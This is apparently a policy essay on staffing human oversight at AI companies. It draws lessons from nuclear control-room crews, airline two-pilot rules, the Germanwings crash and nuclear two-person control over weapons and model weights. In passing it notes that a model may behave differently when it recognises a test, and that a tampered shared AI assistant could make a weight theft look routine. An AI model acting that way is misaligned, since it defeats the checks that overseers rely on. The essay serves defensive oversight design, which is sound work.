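The average workload was 21 for the first reactor operator, 13 for the second and 18 for the supervisor. The highest single score was 80, from a supervisor in a scenario where coolant leaked from a module and the designers had made it impossible for the crew to replace it. Participants scored between 90% and 100% on questions about the state of the plant. The crews completed every task that had a time limit, but left one administrative task without a deadline unfinished because a more urgent problem had come up.

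These results are good, but the trial was small, with two crews and three scenarios for a total of six runs. If crews of three failed 40% of such tests, they would still pass six in a row about one time in twenty. NuScale also ran the trial itself, although it added an observer who had not worked on the control room's design, and NRC staff later watched the recordings.

The staff questioned the assumption that all three operators would be in the control room at the start of each scenario, because the plan allowed one of them to be elsewhere on the site. NuScale replied that the other two could start the response and had plenty of time, and the staff accepted this.

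That answer and much of the NRC's case for approval relied on the plant's design. In May 2021, the agency accepted the smaller crew only for plants that keep certain features. The plant must be able to withstand every accident it is designed for without any action by an operator. In rarer accidents, only two human actions may matter, and one operator must be able to perform either of them from the control room. In the most urgent case NuScale analysed, the crew would have about 90 minutes to add water. The owner of a plant without these features would have to show again that three people were enough.

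The approved minimum crew for up to twelve reactor modules is two senior operators and one operator. The crew needs a second senior operator so that the supervisor can leave the control room. The NRC's advisory committee, whose members had visited the simulator, also judged this crew adequate (NRC, 2021).

The plan had no shift technical advisor. NuScale originally listed 32 tasks for the post, and a review cut the list to 27. Of these, 17 were oversight tasks that the control room supervisor already had, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were administrative. NuScale assigned all 27 to the rest of the crew. The NRC agreed that the displays and automatic monitoring would do much of the advisor's work. It also agreed that the second senior operator could offer an independent opinion, though that person would also be working as one of the two reactor operators.

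An analyst doing a task analysis will tend to count a second person's oversight as duplication, because someone else on the crew already has the same task. This may be harmless for NuScale's reactors, since they are designed to stay safe without operator action. An AI company might use the same reasoning to remove the second of two people who must approve any new reward. Both would read the same evidence, so an analyst could assign the whole task to one of them, and the company would lose the person who could block the other's approval.

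### A rule without a table

NuScale's plan still required each plant's owner to obtain an exemption. The NRC has since created Part 53, an optional set of rules that lets companies base their staffing on analysis from the start. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) contrasts this with earlier approaches to small and multi-reactor plants, which needed exemptions. The commissioners approved Part 53 on 26 March 2026 and published it four days later, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

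Part 53 replaces the table with a staffing plan. For most plants, the company must use an analysis of the work to explain why its proposed numbers, posts and qualifications are enough to maintain safety. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires the NRC to approve the plan. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* then requires the company to keep the crew it promised. Each plant therefore still has a binding minimum, but the minimum may differ between plants.

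The new rules also create a class of plants called self-reliant-mitigation facilities (eCFR, *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*). These plants can meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident (Perkins Coie, *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*). Their reactor operators do not need individual licences, because a general licence covers anyone who holds the job and meets its conditions. The company trains and examines these operators under NRC-approved programmes.

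A self-reliant plant needs enough of these operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually and to ensure that someone is always responsible for the plant. This requirement does not limit how many reactors one person may watch or where that person may sit. Remote operation is therefore possible, but the design must let operators shut down a reactor immediately "from their location", receive its data, and send staff to it promptly.

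Part 53 also requires every plant to make engineering expertise available to the crew in all conditions. The expert must be familiar with the plant and have either a suitable degree or a professional engineer's licence. This preserves part of the advisor's role, but the expert could advise by telephone.

For AI, the staffing numbers matter less than a change in the rule on operator consent. Under the older rule, staff need a licensed operator's knowledge and consent before they use equipment that could affect the reactor's power. Part 53 requires only that a licensed person be monitoring the plant at the time.

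Even this requirement does not apply when a plant automatically adjusts its output to match demand. A person or an automated system must then be able to refuse any request for power that would endanger the plant. Part 53 still requires anyone who works the controls to be a licensed operator, and a licensed operator must approve any emergency departure from the licence.

### A fitted number or a shrinking one

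In an announcement, the NRC presented Part 53 as a way to give companies flexibility "while continuing to ensure safety". NuScale's case supports that view. The general rule would have required up to twelve people to watch reactors that could stay safe without operator action, and people with little to do monitor poorly. In the 1980s, for example, operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania slept on shift.

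The crew of three is also a smaller reduction than it seems, because NuScale has fewer licensed people per reactor than a large conventional plant but slightly more per unit of power. NuScale's trial modelled twelve modules of 50 megawatts each, for a total of 600 megawatts, or one licensed person for every 200. A large conventional reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts with four licensed people, or one for every 250. Lawmakers writing a staffing rule for AI would also have to choose a unit. A minimum of two people per model would require two people at a company that trains one enormous model and a hundred at a company that trains fifty small ones.

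But crew sizes have only gone down. NuScale went from six people to three because the six did well, and it had a commercial reason to try a smaller crew, since it was aiming for staff costs below the industry average, according to Reuters Events' *NuScale targets SMR staff costs below nuclear industry average*. A company gains nothing by testing whether a larger crew would notice more. The company also writes the test scenarios, and although the regulator reviews them, they can't include an accident that nobody has thought of.

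The NRC may soon go further with its proposed rules for microreactors, known as Part 57, which would allow designs for off-site or autonomous operation, according to an NRC summary. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026) reported that the agency asked for comments on both types of operation until 15 June 2026. In July the NRC proposed letting companies under the older rules replace prescriptive requirements with performance-based ones. The summary in NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* does not mention operator numbers, so the staffing table may remain in force.

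The smaller crews seem defensible on safety grounds, because the NRC ties them to physical features of the plant and can withhold approval if those features are missing. The argument is weaker where staff are also meant to limit the power of a company's leaders, because losing those people is itself the danger.

### Filling two seats at an AI company

Suppose a law required an AI developer to have two qualified people on duty at all times, because its agents may ask at any hour to change a reward or restart a run. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one position filled takes 168 / 40 = 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. If leave, illness and training reduce each person's time on duty to 34 hours a week, it takes 4.9 people. Two positions therefore need about ten people.

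By the same calculation, a conventional plant with one reactor needs about 20 licensed people to fill its four posts, and a NuScale plant needs about 15. Ten salaries would be a trivial expense for a leading AI developer, and Anthropic voluntarily moved more than ten times that many people into safety work.

Ten people can keep two seats occupied, but they may not be able to do all the work. Suppose the agents make 24 requests a day, and each approver needs 45 minutes to examine each one. The two approvers together need 24 × 0.75 × 2 × 7 = 252 hours a week. Two seats provide 336 hours, so ten people are enough. If the agents double their requests, the work takes 504 hours, and the company needs about 15 people. The required number is the larger of two results:

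people needed = larger of (168 × seats) and (hours of examination a week), divided by 34

This crude task analysis leaves out surges. If twelve requests arrive at once, the last one waits more than eight hours for review to begin, even though the average weekly workload looks manageable. NuScale tested its crews in their busiest moments for this reason. An AI company could let requests queue, as long as nothing went ahead without approval, but the queue would pressure the approvers to hurry.

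The company might not need anyone at night, because a request to change a reward can wait, whereas a reactor must have an operator at the controls whenever it runs. Three people could keep two seats filled during a 40-hour working week. A request made at six on a Friday evening would then wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning. Companies that race their rivals would probably pay for the other seven people needed for round-the-clock cover. A law could therefore require two approvals and let the company choose the hours.

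### What an AI company lacks

The arithmetic works for any industry, but it needs reliable inputs. NuScale could estimate them because its engineers knew which accidents might happen, how fast each would develop, and what the crew could do about it. AI companies have no such list. They can use incidents such as the flattering GPT-4o update and the attack on Hugging Face as new scenarios for training and testing, but nobody yet knows how many other kinds of failure there are.

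Simulators would help AI companies too, though they would cover less than they do for reactors. A company could take the records of a past training run, insert a harmful change to the reward, and see whether its approvers blocked it. It could also vary their workload and measure when they began to miss harmful changes. These tests would be a better basis for a minimum staffing number than guesswork, and a regulator could demand them now. But engineers understand reactor physics well enough for NuScale's simulator to reproduce an accident in a plant that nobody has built, and no comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will do. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, which is not a problem with reactors.

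A nuclear plant has to keep cooling its reactor after shutdown because the fuel continues to give off heat. A stopped training run just sits idle, so an AI company can take a week to decide what to do next. That gives its approvers even more time than NuScale's operators have. They lose this extra time once someone has copied the weights or released them to the public, because stopping the company's own computers does not stop the copy. The most careful staffing is therefore needed before the weights can be copied or released.

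The lack of a stable design may be the greatest difficulty. When NuScale planned to raise the output of each module from 50 to 60 megawatts, the NRC's staff considered whether that change alone might create new work for the operators. The staff approved the staffing plan eleven months after NuScale submitted it. At OpenAI, the running time of coding agents per hour of human work more than tripled in the summer of 2026. A task analysis from that spring would have been out of date by autumn, long before a regulator working at the NRC's pace had approved it.

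Lawmakers could start with a fixed minimum, as the NRC did in 1983, and use task analysis only to raise it. In the example, the minimum would be two approvers for each sensitive decision, or ten people in total if the company wanted approvals around the clock. The company would have to add people if there were more requests than they could handle. If AI tools later cut the time needed for each request from 45 minutes to five, the company could drop the extra staff but would have to keep two approvers for each decision. That minimum would depend on how many people a chief executive should have to persuade, which can't be determined by measuring workload.

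## Why airliners still need two pilots

Airlines already follow a rule like the one just described for AI. The crew size for each type of airliner depends on an analysis of the work, but there must always be at least two pilots. The analysis allowed airlines to drop a third crew member, the flight engineer, while the fixed minimum has kept them from dropping the second pilot. Manufacturers have nevertheless asked Europe's regulator to consider letting one pilot fly alone while the other sleeps.

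### A workload test and a fixed minimum

In the United States, section 25.1523 of the aviation regulations requires a manufacturer to show that its proposed crew is large enough to operate the aircraft safely, given each person's workload. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then decides whether to certify the aircraft. An appendix lists the work to count: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and other systems, and making command decisions. It also lists conditions that add to the workload, such as urgent procedures, sustained concentration and emergencies.

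A separate rule for airlines, section 121.385, sets a minimum of two pilots and requires the airline to name one of them as pilot in command. Even if a manufacturer proved that one person could do all the work, an American airline would still have to put two pilots in the cockpit. The workload test takes this minimum into account by requiring the manufacturer to consider what happens if one of the two falls ill.

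Europe has the same two layers. The HondaJet, a small business jet, is certified in Europe for one pilot, according to *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025). But European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in any jet, as *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) explains. Large aircraft can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers as small ones, which is one of the main reasons they must have two pilots. Lawmakers could likewise base the fixed minimum for AI on the harm a model could do.

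### The flight engineer's seat

American regulators once used an aircraft's weight to decide whether it needed a third crew member. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) traces the rule to 1948, when regulators required a flight engineer on every airliner certified for a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. Flight engineers had originally repaired aircraft at remote airfields, controlled engine power and watched the fuel. At hearings in 1947, airlines said that domestic flights no longer needed any of this work. Pilots and engineers replied that traffic was growing and that four-engine aircraft were complex.

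Weight was easy to measure but a poor guide to the crew's workload. In the late 1950s, American airlines flew the first Boeing 707s and DC-8s with three people in the cockpit, while the military and foreign versions had no third position. In 1965 the FAA replaced the 17-year-old weight limit with the workload test for newly certified aircraft and approved the DC-9 for two pilots. The computing thresholds in AI bills have a similar weakness, since the size of a training run is a poor indicator of how many decisions people must check.

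The FAA certified the Boeing 737 for two pilots in 1967, but several airlines flew it with three for years because of union contracts and arbitrators' rulings. The dispute escalated in 1980, when the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, for two pilots and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that President Reagan appointed a three-member task force in March 1981, after an agreement with the union averted a walkout. The task force had 120 days to decide whether two pilots could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the next generation of airliners, and whether certifying them for two pilots was consistent with the FAA's legal duty to promote safety.

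### What the task force found

McLucas and colleagues held ten days of hearings, observed dozens of flights from the cockpit, and independently analyzed 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Official investigators had named a crew member as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
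| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and injuries from turbulence aboard Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure than three-person crews, but more per hour. The task force preferred the rate per departure because most accidents happen near airports. It also reviewed the files on the 74 crew-related accidents, but investigators had never considered whether crew size was a cause.

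Other evidence favoured having a third crew member. Two-person crews appeared to report straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews. Three-person crews also reported near-collisions that they had noticed in time to take evasive action, and in 37% of these the third person saw the other aircraft first. But these reports were voluntary, and nobody had verified them. In a separate study of landing accidents, the third person warned the pilot of a deviation in only two of 12 approaches.

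The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, based its case on the pilots' workload. The DC-9-80 automated nine tasks that pilots had performed on the previous model. The company timed the remaining tasks and then flew the aircraft on typical airline routes, adding equipment failures and a simulated pilot collapse. It conceded that the timing method could not measure mental effort, but the task force accepted the method because no better one was ready for use.

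It concluded unanimously that two pilots could fly the aircraft safely and that safety did not justify a third crew member. It found no statistically significant difference between the safety records of two-person and three-person crews, and judged two-person crews "at least as safe". That judgement goes a little further than the data, since finding no difference does not prove that there is none. But two-person crews had by then made more than 19 million departures, so a large disadvantage would probably have been visible. The workload test had removed the third crew member's post after machines took over most of the work, as the test's designers intended.

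### One pilot awake, one asleep

On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that the crew can rest in turns. Manufacturers have proposed carrying only two and letting one sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. A more ambitious proposal is to have a single pilot fly the whole way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both proposals from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and published the results in June 2025.

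The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed about 6,300 pilots and ran two simulator experiments. Zon and Roelen then went through a list of possible events during cruise flight, from an engine failure to a sick passenger, and asked whether one pilot could handle each as safely as two.

If an airliner had only one pilot, people might not notice quickly that the pilot had become incapacitated. In a 1971 simulator study, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. Researchers found no device that could match a colleague. Pilots may have no reason to do anything for long periods while cruising, so a system that detects inactivity can't easily distinguish a calm pilot from an unconscious one. American accident data from the 1980s, cited by Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, show how much a second pilot can matter. Pilots on scheduled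 airline flights became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. Charters and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in aircraft with a single pilot.

Fatigue was a more common problem. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the period with one pilot, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might miss the early signs of fatigue, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew. Simons and Maher (2025) say that existing data on long-haul flights may not settle the question because they do not capture the monotony of flying alone.

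The sleeping pilot might also be of little use at first. Grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator under a procedure that barred the returning captain from acting or deciding for 15 minutes. When the hydraulics failed, six of the nine captains did not fully comply, and several pilots called the waiting period artificial.

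The same experiment tested what happens when pilots can't cross-check each other's decisions. In eight of the 18 scenarios the nine crews flew, the first officer diverted to another airport before the captain was back on duty, and four crews later chose a different airport. One first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot while dealing with the hydraulic failure, and noticed only because an alarm sounded. Most crews handled the workload well, and nine crews are too few to show how often such errors would happen. In the other experiment, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

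Many pilots also told Niedermeier and Buch that they would hesitate to wake a colleague, particularly a captain, without a good reason. An AI company with approvers on call would have the same difficulty. The engineer who made a change would have to decide whether it was important enough to call an approver, and so would control whether anyone checked it.

Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody could currently show that flights with one pilot awake would be as safe as flights with two. They did not conclude that such flights would be dangerous. The manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so they could not estimate how well those systems would work.

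Having only one pilot for the whole flight would require even more of the aircraft. Near the ground, the aircraft would have to detect the pilot's incapacity almost instantly and then land itself. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck point out that such an aircraft would have to fly autonomously, leaving the pilot mainly to monitor it and make decisions in unforeseen events. Equipment that could replace the second pilot could therefore do most of the first pilot's work too.

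EASA now plans to focus on new cockpit technology in aircraft with two pilots. It will consider smaller crews only if experience with two-pilot crews shows that the technology improves safety. The agency said the result was in line with expectations, though Dubois, in *Daily Memo*, called the report a change of heart. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers the idea of single-pilot airliners stalled for now, according to FLYER.

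### Safety and jobs

Pilots' unions have an obvious interest in keeping the second pilot, and critics may suspect that they defend that seat out of self-interest, and that they defended the third seat for the same reason. History gives this suspicion some support. In 1961 an official board had to settle a dispute between pilots and flight engineers over whose members would occupy the third seat. McLucas and colleagues also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says that the union gave up the third seat only after rigorous testing had proved two-person crews safe.

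Those who want smaller crews have interests too. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a report that says their motive is often economic, such as saving on pilots' pay or coping with a shortage of recruits. In 1981 the task force thought it wrong to reduce either side's case to money, and checked each claim.

The union had complained that the FAA made poor choices when it excluded accidents as unrelated to the crew. The task force repeated the calculation with the FAA's own criteria, excluded another 50 accidents, and found that the apparent advantage of two-person crews disappeared. The union's count of crew duties showed more work in two-person cockpits, but many of the duties fell before take-off or after landing, when time is rarely short. Boeing's data also did not support its claim that two-person crews were safer.

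EASA commissioned the European study, and its consultation group included airlines, Airbus, Embraer and Dassault as well as pilots' associations, according to Ferraiuolo (2025), in *Final report on stakeholder engagement*. Some of the evidence, including the survey answers and the fatigue ratings, still came from pilots who might lose work. The 1981 task force discounted an earlier cockpit trial because its crews had "a vested interest in the outcome". The research on sleep inertia and the changed choices of airport are harder to dismiss on those grounds. If a law protected certain posts at AI companies, the people in them would have a similar interest in showing that they were needed, and a regulator would do better to test their claims than to ignore them.

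### Who has to prove what

The two inquiries reached opposite results, though neither had conclusive evidence. In 1981 nobody could show that a third crew member made flying safer, and the position was dropped. The second pilot stayed in 2025 because nobody could show that one pilot was as safe as two.

Part of the difference is experience, since large airliners have no single-pilot record comparable to those 19 million departures. The standard of proof was also different. American certification tests whether a crew is sufficient, and McDonnell Douglas compared its new aircraft with an older DC-9 that already flew with two. The unions wanted each new aircraft tested with both two and three people, but the task force rejected this because no practical experiment could isolate the effect of crew size. If McDonnell Douglas had needed to prove that two people were as safe as three, it would probably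 have failed. The European study required that kind of proof, with today's two-pilot crew as the baseline.

Under both standards, the party that wants a smaller crew has to justify it. When manufacturers withheld the details of their systems, the two-pilot rule stayed in force. AI companies don't have to justify staffing cuts in this way today. A company could remove one of its release approvers without showing anyone that the change was safe, and a government that objected would have to find its own evidence. A staffing law could reverse this by letting a company drop a required post only after showing that its operation would be at least as safe without it.

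The company would then need a baseline, and AI has no equivalent of accidents per million departures. For example, Anthropic reviewed past bugs that people had missed and found how many an AI reviewer would have caught. It did not measure how many bugs people had caught, or how many of those the AI reviewer would have missed. Pilots' advocates have a similar complaint. The white paper on Cleared to Dream argues that statistics undercount pilots' successful interventions, because a problem that the crew fixes completely often leaves no report. It credits crews of at least two with about 50 million safe outcomes. That figure cannot show how many of those problems one pilot would have fixed alone, but the complaint about missing records is sound, and it also applies to an engineer who sends back a bad change before it causes trouble.

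An AI company could measure a baseline by planting harmful changes and counting how many its approvers miss. Suppose two people together miss 2%. To show with 95% confidence that an AI reviewer working alone misses no more than that, the company would need the reviewer to catch every one of 149 planted changes, because 0.98<sup>149</sup> is just under 0.05. If the reviewer missed one, the test would need 236 changes in total. This is feasible, but the company would have to repeat the test whenever it replaced the reviewer with a new model.

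EASA's plan to try new equipment with two pilots on board suggests a better test. A company could run an AI reviewer alongside its human approvers on real work for a year and log every case in which one blocked a change that the other had passed. The approvers might check less carefully when an AI is also checking, which would make the AI look better by comparison, so the company should measure their performance before the trial starts.

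It should also keep that first measurement as the standard, because small losses can add up if each new arrangement only has to be almost as good as the previous one. Suppose a regulator accepts any change that raises the share of missed faults by no more than a tenth of its previous level. After ten such changes, a system that misses 5.2% of faults could have replaced approvers who missed 2%.

This burden of proof will sometimes preserve a post that has become useless, as the weight rule probably did. That seems acceptable for AI companies while there are about ten posts and the companies spend billions on computing.

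### A second person against deliberate harm

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit on the way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked the door and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The aircraft had the two pilots it needed, but one could lock the other out of the cockpit. No test with planted faults would have addressed this.

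Three days later, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times, including at least one qualified pilot. When a pilot left to use the toilet, a flight attendant would usually enter the cockpit. The attendant could not fly the aircraft, but could open the door or call for help. A workload analysis would have shown no need for the attendant, because the attendant had no flying to do.

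In 2016, EASA relaxed its recommendation that two people be in the cockpit at all times and let airlines decide based on their own risk assessments. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the practice in 2017. It said the practice had not made flights safer and had created a new risk, because the cockpit door opened for longer and at more predictable times. Pilots crash airliners deliberately so rarely that no airline could have measured whether the second person prevented any such crashes.

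Letting one pilot sleep would leave the other alone for up to two and a half hours at a time. Zon and Roelen examined a security scenario that covers bombs, hijackers and unruly passengers, but not a pilot who intends to crash the plane. EASA does say that before it considered smaller crews, a future cockpit would need, among other things, a way to prevent security threats.

An AI company that wanted to guard against a rogue employee or executive could draw two lessons from this history. The second person may need less expertise than the first, but must have some way to intervene that the first cannot block. Adding that person also gives someone else access to whatever the company is protecting, so a second employee who could stop a theft of model weights could also steal them.

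## Two-person control over model weights

Two-person control means that nobody can carry out an action without a second authorised person. Any employee who can open the weights could try to steal them, but under this rule they would need an accomplice. The rule suits weights better than most things an AI company might protect, because copying weights is a definite event, unlike a change to a training reward, and the company can't undo it once the copy has left its computers.

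### How a request works

Suppose an engineer wants to move a model's weights to a new group of computers for a test. The engineer files a request that names the model, the reason, the destination and the time needed. A second person checks that the test is real, that it needs a copy of the weights, and that the destination belongs to the company. Each then proves their identity with their own credential, such as a physical key that plugs into a computer. The system opens access for, say, four hours and then closes it. It also records the request and the approval in a log that neither person can alter.

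The separate credentials mean that a thief who steals one person's laptop and password still can't get in. Without the time limit, someone could still use a March approval to open the weights in October. The log can't prevent a theft that both people have agreed on, but it makes the theft harder to hide.

Software can enforce all this by blocking any action until both people approve it, but whoever administers the software might be able to switch the check off. Splitting the encryption key that unlocks the weights gives stronger protection. The company can represent the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and give each key-holder a different point on that line. One point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. Any two points determine the line, and therefore the key. If three people must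 agree, the company can use a curve that takes three points to determine. Protected hardware has to combine the points, because anyone who saw the whole key could then unlock the weights alone.

### The rules for nuclear weapons

Two-person control over model weights is modelled on the American rule for handling nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows an exception. Both must be able to "detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task.

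The two-person rule for nuclear warheads requires a second person who can spot a wrong step, so it is stricter than the cockpit rule that followed the Germanwings crash, which accepted a flight attendant. Requests for model weights are closer to the warhead case, because an approver who doesn't know what the test requires can't tell whether the destination for the weights is sensible or suspicious.

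The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) specifies who may form a pair. Each person must have passed reliability checks and safety training, know the task, and be able to notice a wrong act promptly. Anyone who notices a wrong act must step in immediately to stop it. Two people with only interim certification may not work together, and a guard controlling the entrance may not act as the partner of someone inside.

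Under the same rules, a violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person does nothing. An AI company could adopt this test for its weights. Inspectors would then check the system's permissions for any period in which one employee could have copied the weights alone, and they would not have to prove a theft.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) bars people from two-person teams if they have access to information about how someone might detonate a weapon without authority. By the same logic, the engineers who study weaknesses in a company's access system should not also hold its keys.

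The armed forces use equipment as well as people to control nuclear weapons. *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that the two keys in missile silos are too far apart for one person to turn both in time. US Air Force doctrine also lists coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without an authorised code.

Two-person control restrains the people who handle American nuclear weapons, but the President alone can authorize the weapons' use. An AI company that copied this system exactly would protect its weights from its staff but leave its chief executive free to use them.

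### Standards and company commitments

Most recent guidance builds on the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Level 2 is not designed to stop insiders, though it includes a log that nobody can edit. Level 3 is the first to include approval by more than one person, and is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees.

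At level 3, RAND also wants even authorised users to reach the weights only through restricted interfaces. One option is to limit how fast data can leave the servers. At RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. Such a limit protects the weights even if both approvers are dishonest, as long as they can't raise it.

In March 2026 a task force of security specialists published a draft standard for level 5, written mainly for labs close to automating their own research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires two people to authorise operations on the most sensitive weights. At least one must be a custodian, who holds the highest of five internal clearances. The draft also adopts government guidance that suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's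 deputy security chief contributed, but no company has to follow the draft. In August, IFP was still urging American agencies to agree on guidelines for protecting weights and to test them in a government facility.

According to Anthropic's May 2025 report on its stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. OpenAI lists "multi-party approval" among its protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption, monitoring and detailed logs, but does not say how many people must approve. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's security levels and recommends higher ones for models that could automate AI research.

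These measures work best against outsiders, because an attacker who takes over one employee's account still lacks the second approval. They offer less protection against employees. Anthropic's 2025 standard covered "basic" insiders but not sophisticated ones or anyone a foreign state had recruited or coerced. Under the company's policy at the time, people who could request access to systems that process the weights counted as sophisticated. The second approval would still hinder them, but Anthropic did not claim that its safeguards would stop them.

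None of these commitments clearly binds the chief executive. OpenAI does not say who the approvers are, and its executive leadership may propose changes to the document that contains the commitment. The draft level 5 standard lets a company's own chief security officer certify its sites, and that officer usually reports to the chief executive.

Two-person control over weights also does not prevent unauthorised use of a model or theft of the methods behind it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Such access lets people use a model without holding its weights. An employee can also pass on the methods behind a model, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation is enough for some of them.

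### How many key-holders

Suppose a company has ten key-holders, and each has a 2% chance of turning dishonest or losing control of a credential. If one compromised key-holder is enough to reach the weights, the chance of a breach is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%. If a breach takes two, the chance that exactly one is compromised no longer counts:

1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> − (10 × 0.02 × 0.98<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 1.6%

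If it takes three people, the chance falls to about 0.09%. Requiring a second person cuts the risk by a factor of 11, and requiring a third cuts it by a further factor of 19.

The number of people who hold keys matters as much as the number who must agree. The table uses the same 2% figure and two-person rule, with an assumed 80% chance that the company can reach each key-holder.

| Key-holders | Chance that two or more are compromised | Share of the time when fewer than two can be reached |
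|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1.6% | Under 0.001% |
| 50 | 26% | Practically none |

A company with 50 key-holders and a two-person rule runs a higher risk than one with ten key-holders and no such rule. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply on this point. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company aggressively cuts the number of authorised people, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

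Three key-holders would be too few, because a pair would be unavailable a tenth of the time and the company would soon look for a way around the rule. The same two people would also approve each other's requests every day and might stop checking them carefully. RAND's level 5 forbids any back-up way to recover lost keys, so the company could lose its weights permanently if two of the three key-holders lost theirs. Five to ten key-holders seems reasonable on these assumptions, though the 2% is only an illustration and nobody has measured the real figure.

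### When key-holders are not independent

The calculation assumes that key-holders make their decisions independently, but real colleagues do not. They may be close friends, be on the same side of a company dispute, or all believe that the world would be better off if the weights were public. Once one of them decides to act, the chance that another will join is much higher than 2%. Rotating the pairs makes it harder for two people to collude privately, but it doesn't help when half the team shares the same belief.

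A shared AI assistant creates a similar problem. Suppose all ten key-holders use the same assistant to summarise requests, and there is a 1% chance that someone has tampered with it so that it makes a theft look routine. The chance of a breach then rises from 1.6% to 2.6% under a two-person rule, and from 0.09% to 1.1% under a three-person rule. Even if all ten had to agree, the risk would still be 1%. The company would gain more from having one approver work without the assistant than from adding a third approver.

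In 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes in the repositories that hold its model weights and security systems, especially changes to less sensitive files. This is sensible for catching ordinary mistakes, but if every human reviewer relies on Claude's account of a change, the company has fewer independent checks than reviewers.

A boss shared by all the key-holders is harder to guard against. Suppose the chief executive wants an improper copy of the weights, and each key-holder has a 30% chance of going along with it. The chance that at least two agree is 22% with three key-holders and 85% with ten. The executive can ask each key-holder in turn until two agree, so a larger pool makes the rule weaker. The executive does take a risk, because anyone who refuses could report the request.

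One remedy is to require approval from one key-holder in each of two separate groups before anyone copies the weights. If five key-holders work for the company and five for an outside body, the chance of a breach by independently compromised people is about 0.9%, compared with 1.6% if any two of the ten could approve a copy. More importantly, a chief executive who controlled all five insiders would still need an outside key-holder's approval.

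*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts for a project run by the American government. Congress would empower the board to approve or refuse key decisions, such as training a new model or expanding a system's permissions. A similar board could hold one of the two keys at a private company. The law would also have to prevent the company's leaders from changing the list of key-holders or the approval software on their own, because otherwise they could appoint new key-holders.

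### When AI agents make the requests

Training, testing and running a model all use its weights, and AI agents now do much of this work. If agents filed 500 access requests a day, reviewing each for ten minutes would take 83 hours, and the approvers would probably start to skim.

The draft level 5 standard offers a way to avoid most of these requests. It keeps the weights in isolated enclaves where only tested and signed code may run and nobody may write code interactively. Agents run their experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves. Under such a system, two people could examine a program once, and it could then load the weights thousands of times without another request. They would still have to approve any change to the program and any copy of the weights that left the enclave.

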